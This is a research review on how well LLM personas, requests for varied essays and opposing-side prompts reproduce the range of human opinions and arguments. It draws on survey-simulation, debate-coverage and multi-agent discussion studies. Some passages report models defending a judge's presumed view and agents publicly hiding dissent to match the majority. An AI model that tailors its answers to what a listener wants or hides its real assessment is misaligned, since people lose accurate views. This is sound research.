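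On openly political questions, personas err in the opposite direction. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared personas from three model families with people in three US surveys. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers as in people's. The personas' opinions on unrelated issues were also 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. A real conservative may support a car ban because of a child's asthma, but a conservative persona is more likely to give the answer typical of its party.

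Bang and colleagues found that the usual remedies (a higher temperature, an instruction to be diverse and longer life stories) did little to reproduce people with unusual combinations of views. These changes weakened the correlations mainly by adding noise. Real people with unusual combinations of views tend to keep them, but with a Qwen model, the reliability of the personas' answers over ten days fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level.

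The personas matched people more closely when the researchers gave each one a level of interest in politics, a ranking of values and specific disagreements with its party. Personas with less interest in politics had more of these disagreements. The personas still differed from people more than one sample of people differed from another, and the improvement was only partial in a frontier closed model.

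### Surveys with newer models

Most of the models in *The Chameleon's Limit* were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none was a general-purpose frontier system. Persona collapse may therefore be mainly a problem with small models.

*Answering the persona, not the person* tested GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in October 2026. The researchers built each of 14,000 personas from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, including 21 answers about personal values. They compared each persona's answers with that participant's own on 15 questions about trust, immigration, climate change and other subjects. This design avoids the mismatch between personas and people in the personality test.

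To see how strongly the attributes determined the answers, the researchers calculated

R² × (variance of the model's answers / variance of the people's answers),

where R² is the share of a model's own variation that the attributes predict. The result was 0.19 for people, 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.62 for Gemini. The people's answers varied along 9.7 effective dimensions and the models' along 5.0 and 5.3. That is about half, as in the best case among the smaller models, although the two studies measured dimensions differently.

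The models came close to the typical answer for each profile but not to the matched person's own answer. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the answer expected from a person with those attributes, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. They correlated at only 0.28 with the matched person's own answer.

Asking the same GPT-5-mini personas the same questions three times did not restore the missing differences between individuals. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that the attributes could not explain.

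A wider comparison comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who tested 45 models on 20 sets of survey questions, moral dilemmas and other choices. They described a group of people and, for the post-trained models, asked what percentage would choose each option. This tests a model's knowledge of a group's range of views without requiring it to play each member. The score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

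where P is the people's distribution, Q is the model's estimate and U gives every option the same share. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In practice, the researchers averaged the bottom of the fraction over each set of questions.

If people split 70/30 on a car ban, an estimate of 80/20 is half as far from the truth as 50/50, so it scores 50. An estimate of 90/10 is as far off as 50/50 and scores 0, while 100/0 scores −50. A model can identify the majority view and still do worse than an even split because it leaves out the minority.

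Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Scores fell when five of the models had to estimate a specific group's answers to questions on which groups differ. The average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 5.0 for political groups, but only 1.2 for gender.

Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but lowered them on the questions that divide people most. Hu, Baumann and colleagues estimate that post-training helps models follow the task but makes their estimates too narrow. This narrowing matches the loss of variety during Olmo 3's post-training, and it affects the questions for which people are most likely to want a range of views.

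The best models also did very badly on questions about manipulativeness, belief in conspiracies and humour, often worse than assuming an even split of answers. Reusens and colleagues found that models had trouble playing antagonistic or careless people consistently. A simulated poll on car bans may therefore miss the views of residents who see a ban as a plot to control them, even if the personas include such people.

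Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now far behind the best models. Scores rose with model size and general knowledge, which suggests that newer models would do better. More reasoning made little difference to the scores, as with Qwen3-32B's coverage.

But in results from late 2026, models still matched survey answers poorly. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) gave persona prompts to three leading models and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. That is a demanding comparison, since nobody knows the average without running the survey. But the models also rarely identified which groups differed most, and they were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

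Ratto found that the models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others. They tended to erase differences in lived experience, such as access to services, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. In the car-ban example, personas might disagree strongly about the ban but all describe the same access to a bus.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested digital twins, which are personas modelled on individual people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The accompanying *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

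Some results are more favourable. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a first indication that attributes may relate to answers in models much as they do in people. It advises researchers to use variation in human answers to identify questions where personas are likely to work. But a model may capture roughly how villagers differ from city residents and still exaggerate the difference or leave out villagers who disagree with most other villagers.

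Researchers can correct some of this afterwards. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, personas reduced the average error, but the answers remained much less diverse than people's. The researchers then used a mathematical adjustment to spread out the answers without changing their averages, which brought the distributions much closer to the human ones. This can improve the percentages in a simulated poll, but it can't add reasons that no persona gave.

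### Names and interviews

The wording of a persona prompt also affects how stereotyped the answers are. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found that the results were highly sensitive to wording. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, looked for wording that works better.

Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 groups. Each prompt assigned the role in one of three ways: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", or a short interview in which the persona has already answered questions about herself. It also conveyed race and gender in one of three ways: a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia", a plain description, or categories like those on a form.

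To measure stereotyping, the researchers counted marked words, those that appear significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas. Marked words included "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for several non-White groups. Surnames and the interview format each reduced the number of marked words in all five models. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson had found a similar benefit from first names.

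Personas with fewer stereotypes do not necessarily express more accurate opinions. Lutz and colleagues also gave the models 100 survey questions and measured the distance between the personas' answers and those of the corresponding group of Americans. In the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the distance was 0.14 with most prompts, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The interview format lowered it to 0.12 when the interview described the group explicitly, but left it at 0.14 when a surname indicated the group.

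A surname may reduce stereotyping partly because it gives the model less information about the group. It can also suggest the wrong group. Models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

No wording gave the larger models a realistic spread of opinion. Llama 3.3 70B was good at identifying a group's majority view, but in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 99.9%, so its answers were further from people's than random answers were. A user who wants to hear from retired nurses on both sides of a car ban may have to write the disagreement into the personas, such as one nurse who drives to appointments and another who has asthma.

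## Asked for many different arguments, how much of a human debate does a model cover?

A user who wants the arguments for and against a car ban can ask a model for ten essays that disagree with one another, without describing any personas. Kim and colleagues measured how much of a real public debate a model covers when asked this way. They also tried asking only the question, and using a prompt that described a real writer. The prompt describing a writer is the closest test so far of what a persona does to a model's arguments.

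### Real debates and three prompts

The human essays came from two American publications. The New York Times series *Room for Debate*, which ended in 2018, asked several invited writers a question, and they typically answered in about 350 words. In a Boston Review forum, commissioned writers reply to a lead essay, usually in about 1,150 words. The researchers excluded debates whose answers depend on fast-changing events, and used 1,039 essays from 195 Times debates and 448 from 61 Boston Review forums.

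Five models wrote another 23,381 essays on the same questions: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. They worked under three conditions:

- **Bare question.** The model saw only the debate question and wrote each essay in a separate session.
- **Request for variety.** The model wrote as many essays as the debate had human writers, all in one answer. The prompt told it to vary the positions, central claims, supporting reasons and structure as much as possible.
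- **Writer sketch.** The model wrote each essay as one of the human writers, from an anonymous description of that person's background, main argument and tone.

As before, an argument is unique if it substantially overlaps with no other from the same group in the same debate.

### The bare question

In the Times debates, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the Boston Review forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

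To get the 3.4% figure, the researchers chose one representative main argument per model for each debate and compared the five, which left out each model's rarer arguments. The figure therefore shows that one company's default answer nearly always matches another's, but it doesn't measure how much a user would gain by resampling a single model.

Of the models' arguments, 77% matched at least one human argument in the same debate. On yes-or-no questions, the models' essays took a strong position less often than human essays did (63.4% compared with 76.1%).

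### The request for variety

When Kim and colleagues asked for a varied set, the share of unique main arguments within each model's own set was:

| Writer of the set | Unique main arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% |
| People | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% |

The human figure differs slightly from the earlier 65.3% because it uses every writer in a debate instead of samples of at most five. The models' figures can't be compared with the 3.4%, which comes from five different models. The study gives no matching figure for plain resamples of one model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

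The request also lowered the share of essays that supported the proposition from 56.1% to 49.6%, almost the same as the human share of 49.7%. But only 66.4% of the essays took a strong position.

A vaguer instruction does much less. When Yao told models to consider diverse perspectives, the average distance between their opinions hardly changed. Each answer came from a separate session, so the model could not see the opinions it had already given. Writing the whole set in one answer probably helps for the same reason that planning a list of product ideas does.

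Gemini's arguments were far more varied than Claude's, but its sets covered only slightly more of the distinct human main arguments in a debate, 55% compared with 50%. Pooling the sets from all five models raised coverage to 73.9% in the Times debates and 63.1% in the Boston Review forums.

The pooled sets included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. The models recovered broad, direct answers most easily and more often missed arguments that rested on a particular example, a narrow proposal or the writer's own framing of the question. For example, one of four people who discussed overcrowding in national parks suggested higher entrance fees, and no model did.

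The models may have seen some of these essays in training, which could have helped them. To check, Kim and colleagues looked separately at six Boston Review forums from May 2025 to February 2026. All six appeared after the cutoff for Gemini's training data, and at least one after the cutoffs for GPT and Claude. The models still covered 53.8% of the human arguments when asked for variety, and still produced far fewer unique arguments than people did when given only the question.

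### Are Americans too obsessed with cleanliness?

Nine people answered this question for the Times. The table lists some of the main arguments and counts who made them:

| Main argument | People, out of 9 | Models, bare question, out of 5 | Models, request for variety, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hygiene that prevents disease, but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
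| Teach and enforce hand washing, which saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The obsession began in the 19th century, and advertisers keep it alive | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strict control over suburban life is futile, and peace comes from accepting mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Purification rituals are a search for the sacred, not just a neurosis | 1 | 0 | 1 |
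| The obsession cuts people off from one another | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans are clean in private but careless in public | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five models answered the bare question with the same compromise. When asked for variety, four of the five added arguments about hand washing and advertising. The arguments about culture, suburban life and religion each appeared in only one model, so a user who asked a single model would probably have missed most of them. These three arguments also depart furthest from the question, because they are more about what cleanliness means to people than about how much Americans should wash.

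### How much would other people cover?

To judge whether 50% to 55% is a poor result, we need to know how much of the debate a second group of people would cover. Kim and colleagues do not report this, but their data allow a rough estimate. If 61.9% of people's main arguments were unique, 38.1% matched an argument by another writer in the same debate. The average debate had about five writers, and each model wrote the same number of essays. By this estimate, a model's varied set of essays covered more of the human arguments (50% to 55%) than the other invited writers did (38.1%).

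The estimate probably favours the models, because editors try not to invite two people who will say the same thing, so the writers on one panel may overlap less with each other than with a second panel. For the same reason, the writers in these debates probably give a wider range of arguments than five randomly chosen people, who might all have said that Americans should wash their hands and worry less.

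Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, did compare models with a second group of people, although not on arguments. They used unusual uses for objects, lists of unrelated words, and Harry Potter fan fiction. They split the human responses into two samples of equal size and counted how many in the first had a close neighbour in the second, as measured by embeddings. Then they replaced the second sample with the same number of responses from a model:

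| Share of human responses covered | Unusual uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Models at temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Models at temperature 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The models fell furthest behind people on responses unlike most others. In the fan fiction, they more often missed passages with fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. This resembles the Times debates, where they missed one-off arguments.

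The researchers tested five small, open models and did not ask them for variety, so the result is better evidence of what models say by default than of what they can say when asked for variety. People's coverage was also much higher than I would expect from my rough figure of 38.1%, partly because a match required only similar embeddings and the samples were much larger. Coverage figures therefore mean little without a human comparison on the same material.

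### An earlier, more favourable result

Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) concluded in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* that GPT-4 could produce about as many perspectives as people. They gave models short statements about social norms, such as "It's good to be a hard worker", and claims from an online debating forum. The prompt asked for as many opinions as possible from people who agree or disagree, and for the criteria behind each opinion, such as productivity or burnout.

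To find out how many perspectives GPT-4 could produce, the researchers kept asking for more opinions, up to 20 per statement. They also paid crowd-workers to write at least three opinions on each side. GPT-4 extracted the criteria from the workers' opinions and grouped criteria with similar meanings. The average number of groups per statement was:

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms, agree | 9.2 | 8.1 |
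| Social norms, disagree | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Forum claims, agree | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Forum claims, disagree | 11.0 | 8.3 |

One person usually produced fewer groups than GPT-4, but two people together tended to match or exceed it. Naming criteria seems to have helped mainly the weaker models. When the prompt included one worked example, naming criteria raised the average distance between GPT-4's reasons on social norms only from 0.388 to 0.392.

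This result is compatible with the gaps Kim and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Hayati and colleagues counted criteria, but a model and a group of people can each have eight criteria and share only a few. In the Times debates, Gemini's set would also have looked better than people's if the researchers had counted only unique arguments. Hayati and colleagues also compared the most frequent criteria. GPT-4's matched people's 46% of the time for opinions that agreed with a statement and 40% for those that disagreed. Hayati and colleagues did not test how well the opinions matched those in the wider world.

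A criterion is also much broader than an argument. In the car-ban debate, "health" could mean cleaner air, which favours a ban, or missed hospital appointments, which count against one. The comparison groups also differed. A crowd-worker paid $2 for opinions on five statements had less reason to look for an unusual argument than a specialist writing for a newspaper.

GPT-4's count may also be somewhat inflated. In one example, a single opinion against hard work listed peace of mind, contentment and restfulness as its criteria. Whether these count as one perspective or three depends on the grouping, and human checkers agreed only about 81% of the time that the criteria in a group had similar meanings.

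### New arguments or padding?

Between 40% and 52% of the main arguments in the models' varied sets for the Times matched none of the human writers' arguments. In the pooled Boston Review sets, the figure was 72%. The models may have found good points that people had missed, or they may have filled a quota with claims that few people would defend.

Many of the examples fit neither reading well. Three models generated the argument that restaurants should take salt shakers off their tables so people eat less sodium. None of the six human writers made this argument, though it is not new. The answers from all five models included limiting access to crowded national parks through reservations, which none of the four writers on that debate had supported. A panel of four or six people leaves out many ordinary arguments.

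Most of the people's own main arguments (61.9%) also matched no other writer's. Similarly, in the study by Yang and colleagues, about 8% of the models' unusual uses at temperature 1 fell outside the range of the human sample, compared with 10% of the uses from the second group of people.

A debate about Silicon Valley's influence in Washington gives more support to the idea of padding. When given the bare question, all five models gave the answer that technology workers improve public services but threaten democratic accountability. When asked for variety, all five also produced the argument that bringing such workers into government was a necessary remedy for poor services, which no human writer had argued. This is essentially the first half of their compromise answer to the bare question, presented as a separate position. All five omitted one writer's point that the industry's lack of demographic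 diversity prevents it from serving everyone well.

Asking people whether they support an argument, or at least find it defensible, could separate new arguments from padding. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking validity in this way alongside any measure of coverage, and removing paraphrases so that they do not count as separate views. Kim and colleagues removed duplicates but did not have people judge the additional arguments. They caution that a distinctive argument is not necessarily a good one.

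Models have trouble recognising paraphrases. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) took 762 opinions from a debating site and had GPT-4o rewrite each one five times in the style of Reddit comments. They then combined several rewrites at a time into paragraphs and asked 12 models how many distinct opinions each paragraph contained. The best model gave the exact number 36% of the time, compared with 44% for people. On the 47 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high, often because models mistook new wording for a new opinion.

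This was a test of reading, mostly with small or older models, and the breakdown of errors covers only the hardest paragraphs. It still suggests how padding could arise, since a model that counts two versions of the clean-air argument as different may offer both when a user asks for ten arguments.

### Different reasons for the same conclusion

Two people can favour a car ban for different reasons, so a debate can be varied even where its conclusions are not. To study this, Kim and colleagues selected 16 Times debates in which at least three people and all five models had reached the same main argument. They then compared the supporting reasons:

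| Essays compared | Unique supporting reasons |
|---|---|
| People | 41.0% |
| Five models, bare question | 9.1% |
| Five models, request for variety | 22.9% |
| Five models, sketch of the same writer | 6.8% |
| One model, sketches of different writers | 18.4% |

People tended to support their conclusions with particular cases and concrete measures. One cited Hurricane Sandy to show the harm done by poor flood protection, and another wanted bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. The models' arguments relied more on general principles, such as the independence of crime laboratories from the police, and on unnamed research, as in "research indicates" followed by a claim about reoffending.

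In 26 yes-or-no debates, Kim and colleagues found that essays from the models' varied sets shared more reasons with one another than human essays did. For two essays on opposite sides, an average of 12.7% of reasons overlapped when models wrote them and 6.5% when people did. For example, the warning that bans can push children into more dangerous informal work appeared in model essays both for and against applying Western child labour standards in developing countries. For two essays on the same side, the overlap was 60% to 66% for models and 35% to 41% for people.

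### Writing as a real person

In these 16 debates, the writer sketches come close to testing the effect of a persona alone. The writers had all reached much the same main argument, so their sketches differed mainly in background and tone. If a writer's background leads a model to new reasons, essays from different sketches should give different reasons.

Giving a model sketches of different people varied its reasons to some extent. When one model wrote from different sketches, 18.4% of its supporting reasons were unique, ranging from 15.3% for GPT to 22.2% for MiniMax. When five models wrote from the same sketch, only 6.8% were unique, so the sketch did influence the reasons. But people who shared a conclusion still had more than twice as many unique reasons as a model that wrote from descriptions of them.

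The 18.4% has no exact baseline, because the researchers do not report how often one model's reasons are unique when it answers the bare question repeatedly. They do provide a fair comparison for human coverage. For every human writer, each model wrote one essay from the sketch and one from the bare question. The table gives the share of people's supporting reasons that also appeared in each model's essays:

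| | Bare question | Writer sketches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 44.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 39.6% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 46.5% |

The sketches added between 0.5 and 9.2 percentage points. When the researchers counted only equivalent reasons, the sketches raised the shares from 7–10% to 11–15%. Pooling the models' essays removed the gain on the broader measure. The overlap between people and models was then 43.8% with the bare question and 42.9% with the sketches.

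A likely explanation is that a short sketch gives a writer's profession but not their experiences in it. A model told to write as a retired nurse who opposes a car ban can infer that she cares about patients, but the user would have to tell it that the last bus from her village leaves before the clinic closes.

The sketches also left the form of the essays largely unchanged. About 89% of the paragraphs in the sketched Times essays consisted of claims and reasons, compared with 71.5% in people's essays, which contained more explanation and storytelling.

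Other studies also find that personas affect opinions somewhat. In Yao's experiment, a single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher" increased the average distance between opinions about 2.5 times as much as the best simple alternative, assigning a personality trait. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently increase the distance further, and reduced it in some models. But the experiment did not compare these opinions with human ones, so it is unclear whether the added range includes views that people hold.

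*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares models with people using book reviews. Personas generally changed how many of the subjective aspects of people's reviews the models covered, but they did not always give the best coverage. In the OLMo models, raising the temperature affected the topics covered more than personas did.

A model can also mention an argument without giving it much weight. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,980 discussions among groups of five model agents, on 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had debated. Participants rated a ready-made list of considerations and ranked the possible policies, so they didn't have to come up with arguments themselves. The models' ratings and rankings were still only about a third as spread out as people's. People's views usually move closer together during such discussions, but the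 models' views moved apart, and persona prompts did not restore the human pattern.

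## Does arguing the opposite side bring out new considerations?

Prompts that ask a model to argue the opposite side draw on research in which people either think of reasons against their own view or hear those reasons from someone else.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argue in *Considering the opposite* that several errors of judgement occur because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran one experiment on how people take in new evidence about social issues and another on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, they led participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. This reduced bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

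Telling people to be fair probably does little because most think they already are, whereas telling them to consider the opposite gives them a specific task. Yao's vague instruction to consider diverse perspectives also had little effect on models.

Considering the opposite also reduces anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less affected by such a number after listing arguments against it.

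These experiments measured bias, not the number of new considerations, and someone can correct a biased judgement by giving more weight to a fact they already knew. The results are a good reason to consider the opposite before deciding, but they are weaker evidence that doing so produces new ideas.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the group's view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works as well as sincere disagreement, and describes two experiments on the question in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

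In the first experiment, participants sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured a low sum. The messages they saw from the rest of the group were scripted. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high sum out of conviction. In others, the same member made identical arguments after the experimenter asked for a devil's advocate.

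Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate helps more when the group knows what the advocate really thinks. Participants discussed a management problem and then suggested as many solutions as they could. They either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, or knew that it agreed or disagreed with the assigned arguments. None of these versions significantly changed the number or quality of the solutions. Only a sincere dissenter, again using the same script, had a significant effect. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part, since nobody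 can change a role-player's mind.

Other research is more favourable to devil's advocates. A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, cited in De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people made better judgements with a devil's advocate than without one. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups with a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option, but only if their members had disagreed from the start. A devil's advocate may therefore help a group choose between options without helping it think of more.

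Someone who asks a model to argue the opposite side knows that the reply is not a sincere objection, and may respond as Nemeth's participants did, by thinking of more reasons for their own view. These experiments used scripted arguments, so they could test how people respond to arguments but not whether a model's arguments contain anything new.

### A new verdict, new reasons or a new framing

Reversing an answer can change its verdict, the reasons it gives or its framing, meaning what it takes the question to be about. An opposing-case prompt guarantees only a new verdict. The table shows how replies to "Give the strongest case against banning cars from city centres" might differ:

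| | Verdict | Reasons | What the question is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer | Ban cars | Cleaner air and safer streets | The harm that traffic does in the centre |
| Mirror-image reply | Don't ban them | Electric cars will clean the air anyway, and lower speed limits would make the streets safe | The harm that traffic does in the centre |
| Reply with a new reason | Don't ban them | Patients from villages without a bus would miss hospital appointments | What a ban would do to people who travel in |
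| Reply with a new framing | Don't ban them yet | Villagers depend on the centre but have no vote in the city | Who has the right to decide |

The mirror-image reply reaches the opposite conclusion by rebutting each of the default reply's reasons. It still treats the ban as a way to deal with fumes and accidents, so a reader learns that these benefits are open to doubt but not that anything else is at stake. By contrast, the villagers' lack of a vote doesn't really favor either verdict, since a supporter of the ban could accept this point and propose a regional referendum.

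Asking a model to argue the opposite side encourages a mirror-image reply, because the prompt repeats the proposition and asks only for the other side. Models do seem to stay within one framing, since in Kim and colleagues' study, model-written essays on opposite sides shared more reasons than human-written ones did.

### Can a model argue well against its default answer?

People who play devil's advocate can struggle to argue for what they don't believe, so their counterarguments may be superficial, according to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). A model might have a similar weakness if its training favours one side.

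Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They began with 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers treated its most common answer as its prior position, which is close to a default answer. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's position, which left 145.

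The models then debated each other in pairs, with three turns of about 200 words each, and argued both sides of every question. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged who won. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which rank players by whom they beat, as in chess. All four models had higher ratings when defending their prior position than when arguing against it.

A different judge, GPT-5, compared arguments that the same model made for and against its prior position on the same question. In contrast to the earlier result, the judge usually preferred the arguments against the prior position, rating them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and engaged more with the opponent.

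The models may have won more often when defending their prior position because the judge already agreed with it. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time, whichever model was defending it. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior position played a substantial part. Models also tend to share positions. For instance, they consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise when the two conflicted. A debater defending its prior position was therefore probably often defending the judge's too.

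If so, the ratings show little about how well the models argued, and the direct comparison of arguments is better evidence. That comparison suggests that models don't have the difficulty human advocates do. Asking a model to argue the opposite side can produce a clear and relevant case even on questions where its position is stable. But both judges were models, and neither assessed whether an argument was new, so a reply that only mirrored the original argument could still score well on clarity, relevance and evidence.

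When the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's prior position, the models often chose to defend the judge's side, which they rarely did without the description. A user who reveals an opinion and then asks a model which side it would argue may therefore hear that opinion defended. In debates where the models took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. If people share this bias, an opposing case may seem stronger than it is because they read it last.

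### Arguing every side to find the right answer

Researchers first used opposing arguments mainly to make models more accurate. In *"Let's Argue Both Sides"* (Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, 2024), a model wrote arguments for and against each possible answer to a question, then chose the answer with the strongest case. In another version, it listed the assumptions under which each answer would be correct and chose the most plausible set. The researchers tested each of nine models on the same nine tasks.

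The method beat both a plain question and step-by-step reasoning in 38 of the 81 cases, or 47%. A win by either of its two versions apparently counted, so if all four prompts had been equally good, the method would still have won about half the time.

The benefit depended on the task. All nine models improved at judging the quality of arguments, and the score of Gemma 2B, a very small model, rose from 59% to 81%. But on a test of common sense, Llama 3 70B's score fell from 80% to 75%. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that building a case for a wrong answer can lead a capable model away from the right answer it would otherwise have given. Irrelevant personas pose the same risk on factual questions. For questions of opinion, the useful part of the method is the list of arguments, which is discarded when the model makes its final choice.

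### Do longer debates bring up new arguments?

After reading an opposing case, a user can ask for a reply to it, then a reply to that reply. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) measured whether later turns of a debate add anything. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated 71 motions from a university debating championship. They debated each motion in six languages, with two sides and eight turns per debate.

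Another model extracted between one and four arguments from each turn. Lai then compared each argument with all the earlier ones in the same debate and kept the highest embedding similarity:

r(a) = max cos(a, b), over all arguments b from earlier turns.

The score for a turn is the average of r over its arguments. Suppose a speaker argues that electric cars will clean the air anyway and that villagers would miss appointments. If their closest earlier arguments have similarities of 0.8 and 0.4, the turn scores 0.6. A higher score means the speaker is returning to earlier material.

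In a second set of debates, Lai added an instruction to introduce at least one new argument, example, cause, effect on some group or trade-off in every turn, and to extend earlier points instead of restating them. The score fell in all six languages with all three embedding models, but only slightly. In English it fell by 0.022, 0.006 or 0.017, depending on the embedding model. The number of arguments per turn stayed about the same, so the score did not fall just because the speakers said less.

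A drop of 0.02 could come from phrasing alone. On the main embedding model, Chinese debates scored 0.047 higher than English ones, but the gap shrank to 0.009 when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and scored them again. Most of the original gap, which was about twice the size of the instruction's effect, therefore came from the language and how the embedding model represents it.

The score also correlated weakly with human labels for repetition, with a rank correlation of 0.195 on 200 pairs of arguments. One reason is that a rebuttal has to mention the claim it rebuts. For example, "Electric cars will clean the air anyway" resembles "a ban would clean the air" but does not repeat it.

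Some evidence suggests that the instruction did more than change the wording. A separate model rated the English debates significantly higher with the instruction, both for engagement between the speakers and for the quality of their final arguments. The Chinese debates did not improve significantly on either measure, although their similarity scores had fallen by almost as much as those of the English debates.

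### Copies of one model in opposed roles

The debates above were between models from different companies, but researchers more often use copies of a single model, each with its own role. An influential early example is *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, a 2024 paper by Tian Liang, Zhiwei He and others. The paper addresses the concern that a model that has settled on an answer stops producing new ideas when asked to reconsider. An opponent told to disagree might prevent this.

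Later work has found that the copies, or agents, often end up agreeing, partly because each one sees what the others have said. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied this by asking every agent for its answer twice in each round, once in front of the group and once in a separate query with a promise that nobody would be shown the answer. An agent withheld dissent if its private answer had differed from the majority's but it publicly gave the majority's answer.

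Their model of a discussion uses three quantities. The first, c, is how often agents in the minority withhold their dissent. The second, a, is how often those who do so also adopt the majority's answer in private. The third, γ, is the net rate at which agents who face open disagreement change to the correct answer. A small correct minority grows if

(1 − c)γ > ca,

that is, if open dissent corrects agents faster than silence converts them. Solving for c gives the critical rate of withholding,

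c\* = γ / (γ + a).

For example, if γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, c\* is about 0.55. When agents withhold 40% of the time, the two sides of the inequality are 0.36 and 0.20, so the minority grows. When they withhold 70% of the time, the two sides are 0.18 and 0.35, so the minority disappears.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on a hidden-profile task, in which each member of a group has different facts and only the combined facts reveal the right choice. Agents withheld less information when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. The further the rate of withholding rose above the critical rate, the less discussion improved the group's accuracy.

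Models that reason before answering withheld less information but adopted the majority's answer more readily. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and omit evidence against it. Switching off their reasoning made discussion more useful.

However, telling agents to speak up doesn't always help. When the researchers forced four models never to withhold their views, only GPT-4o-mini benefited. The other three already gave the same answers in public as in private, so they had no hidden disagreement to bring out.

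The question of a car ban has no correct answer for a minority to discover. If reconsidering favours neither side, γ is zero and the inequality cannot hold. Under this model, a minority view would then shrink in any discussion where the agents who hold it sometimes keep quiet and sometimes adopt the majority's view. This extends the model beyond what Mansuri and colleagues tested, and discussions can turn out differently. In Flechtner's simulated citizens' assemblies, for example, the agents' views moved apart.

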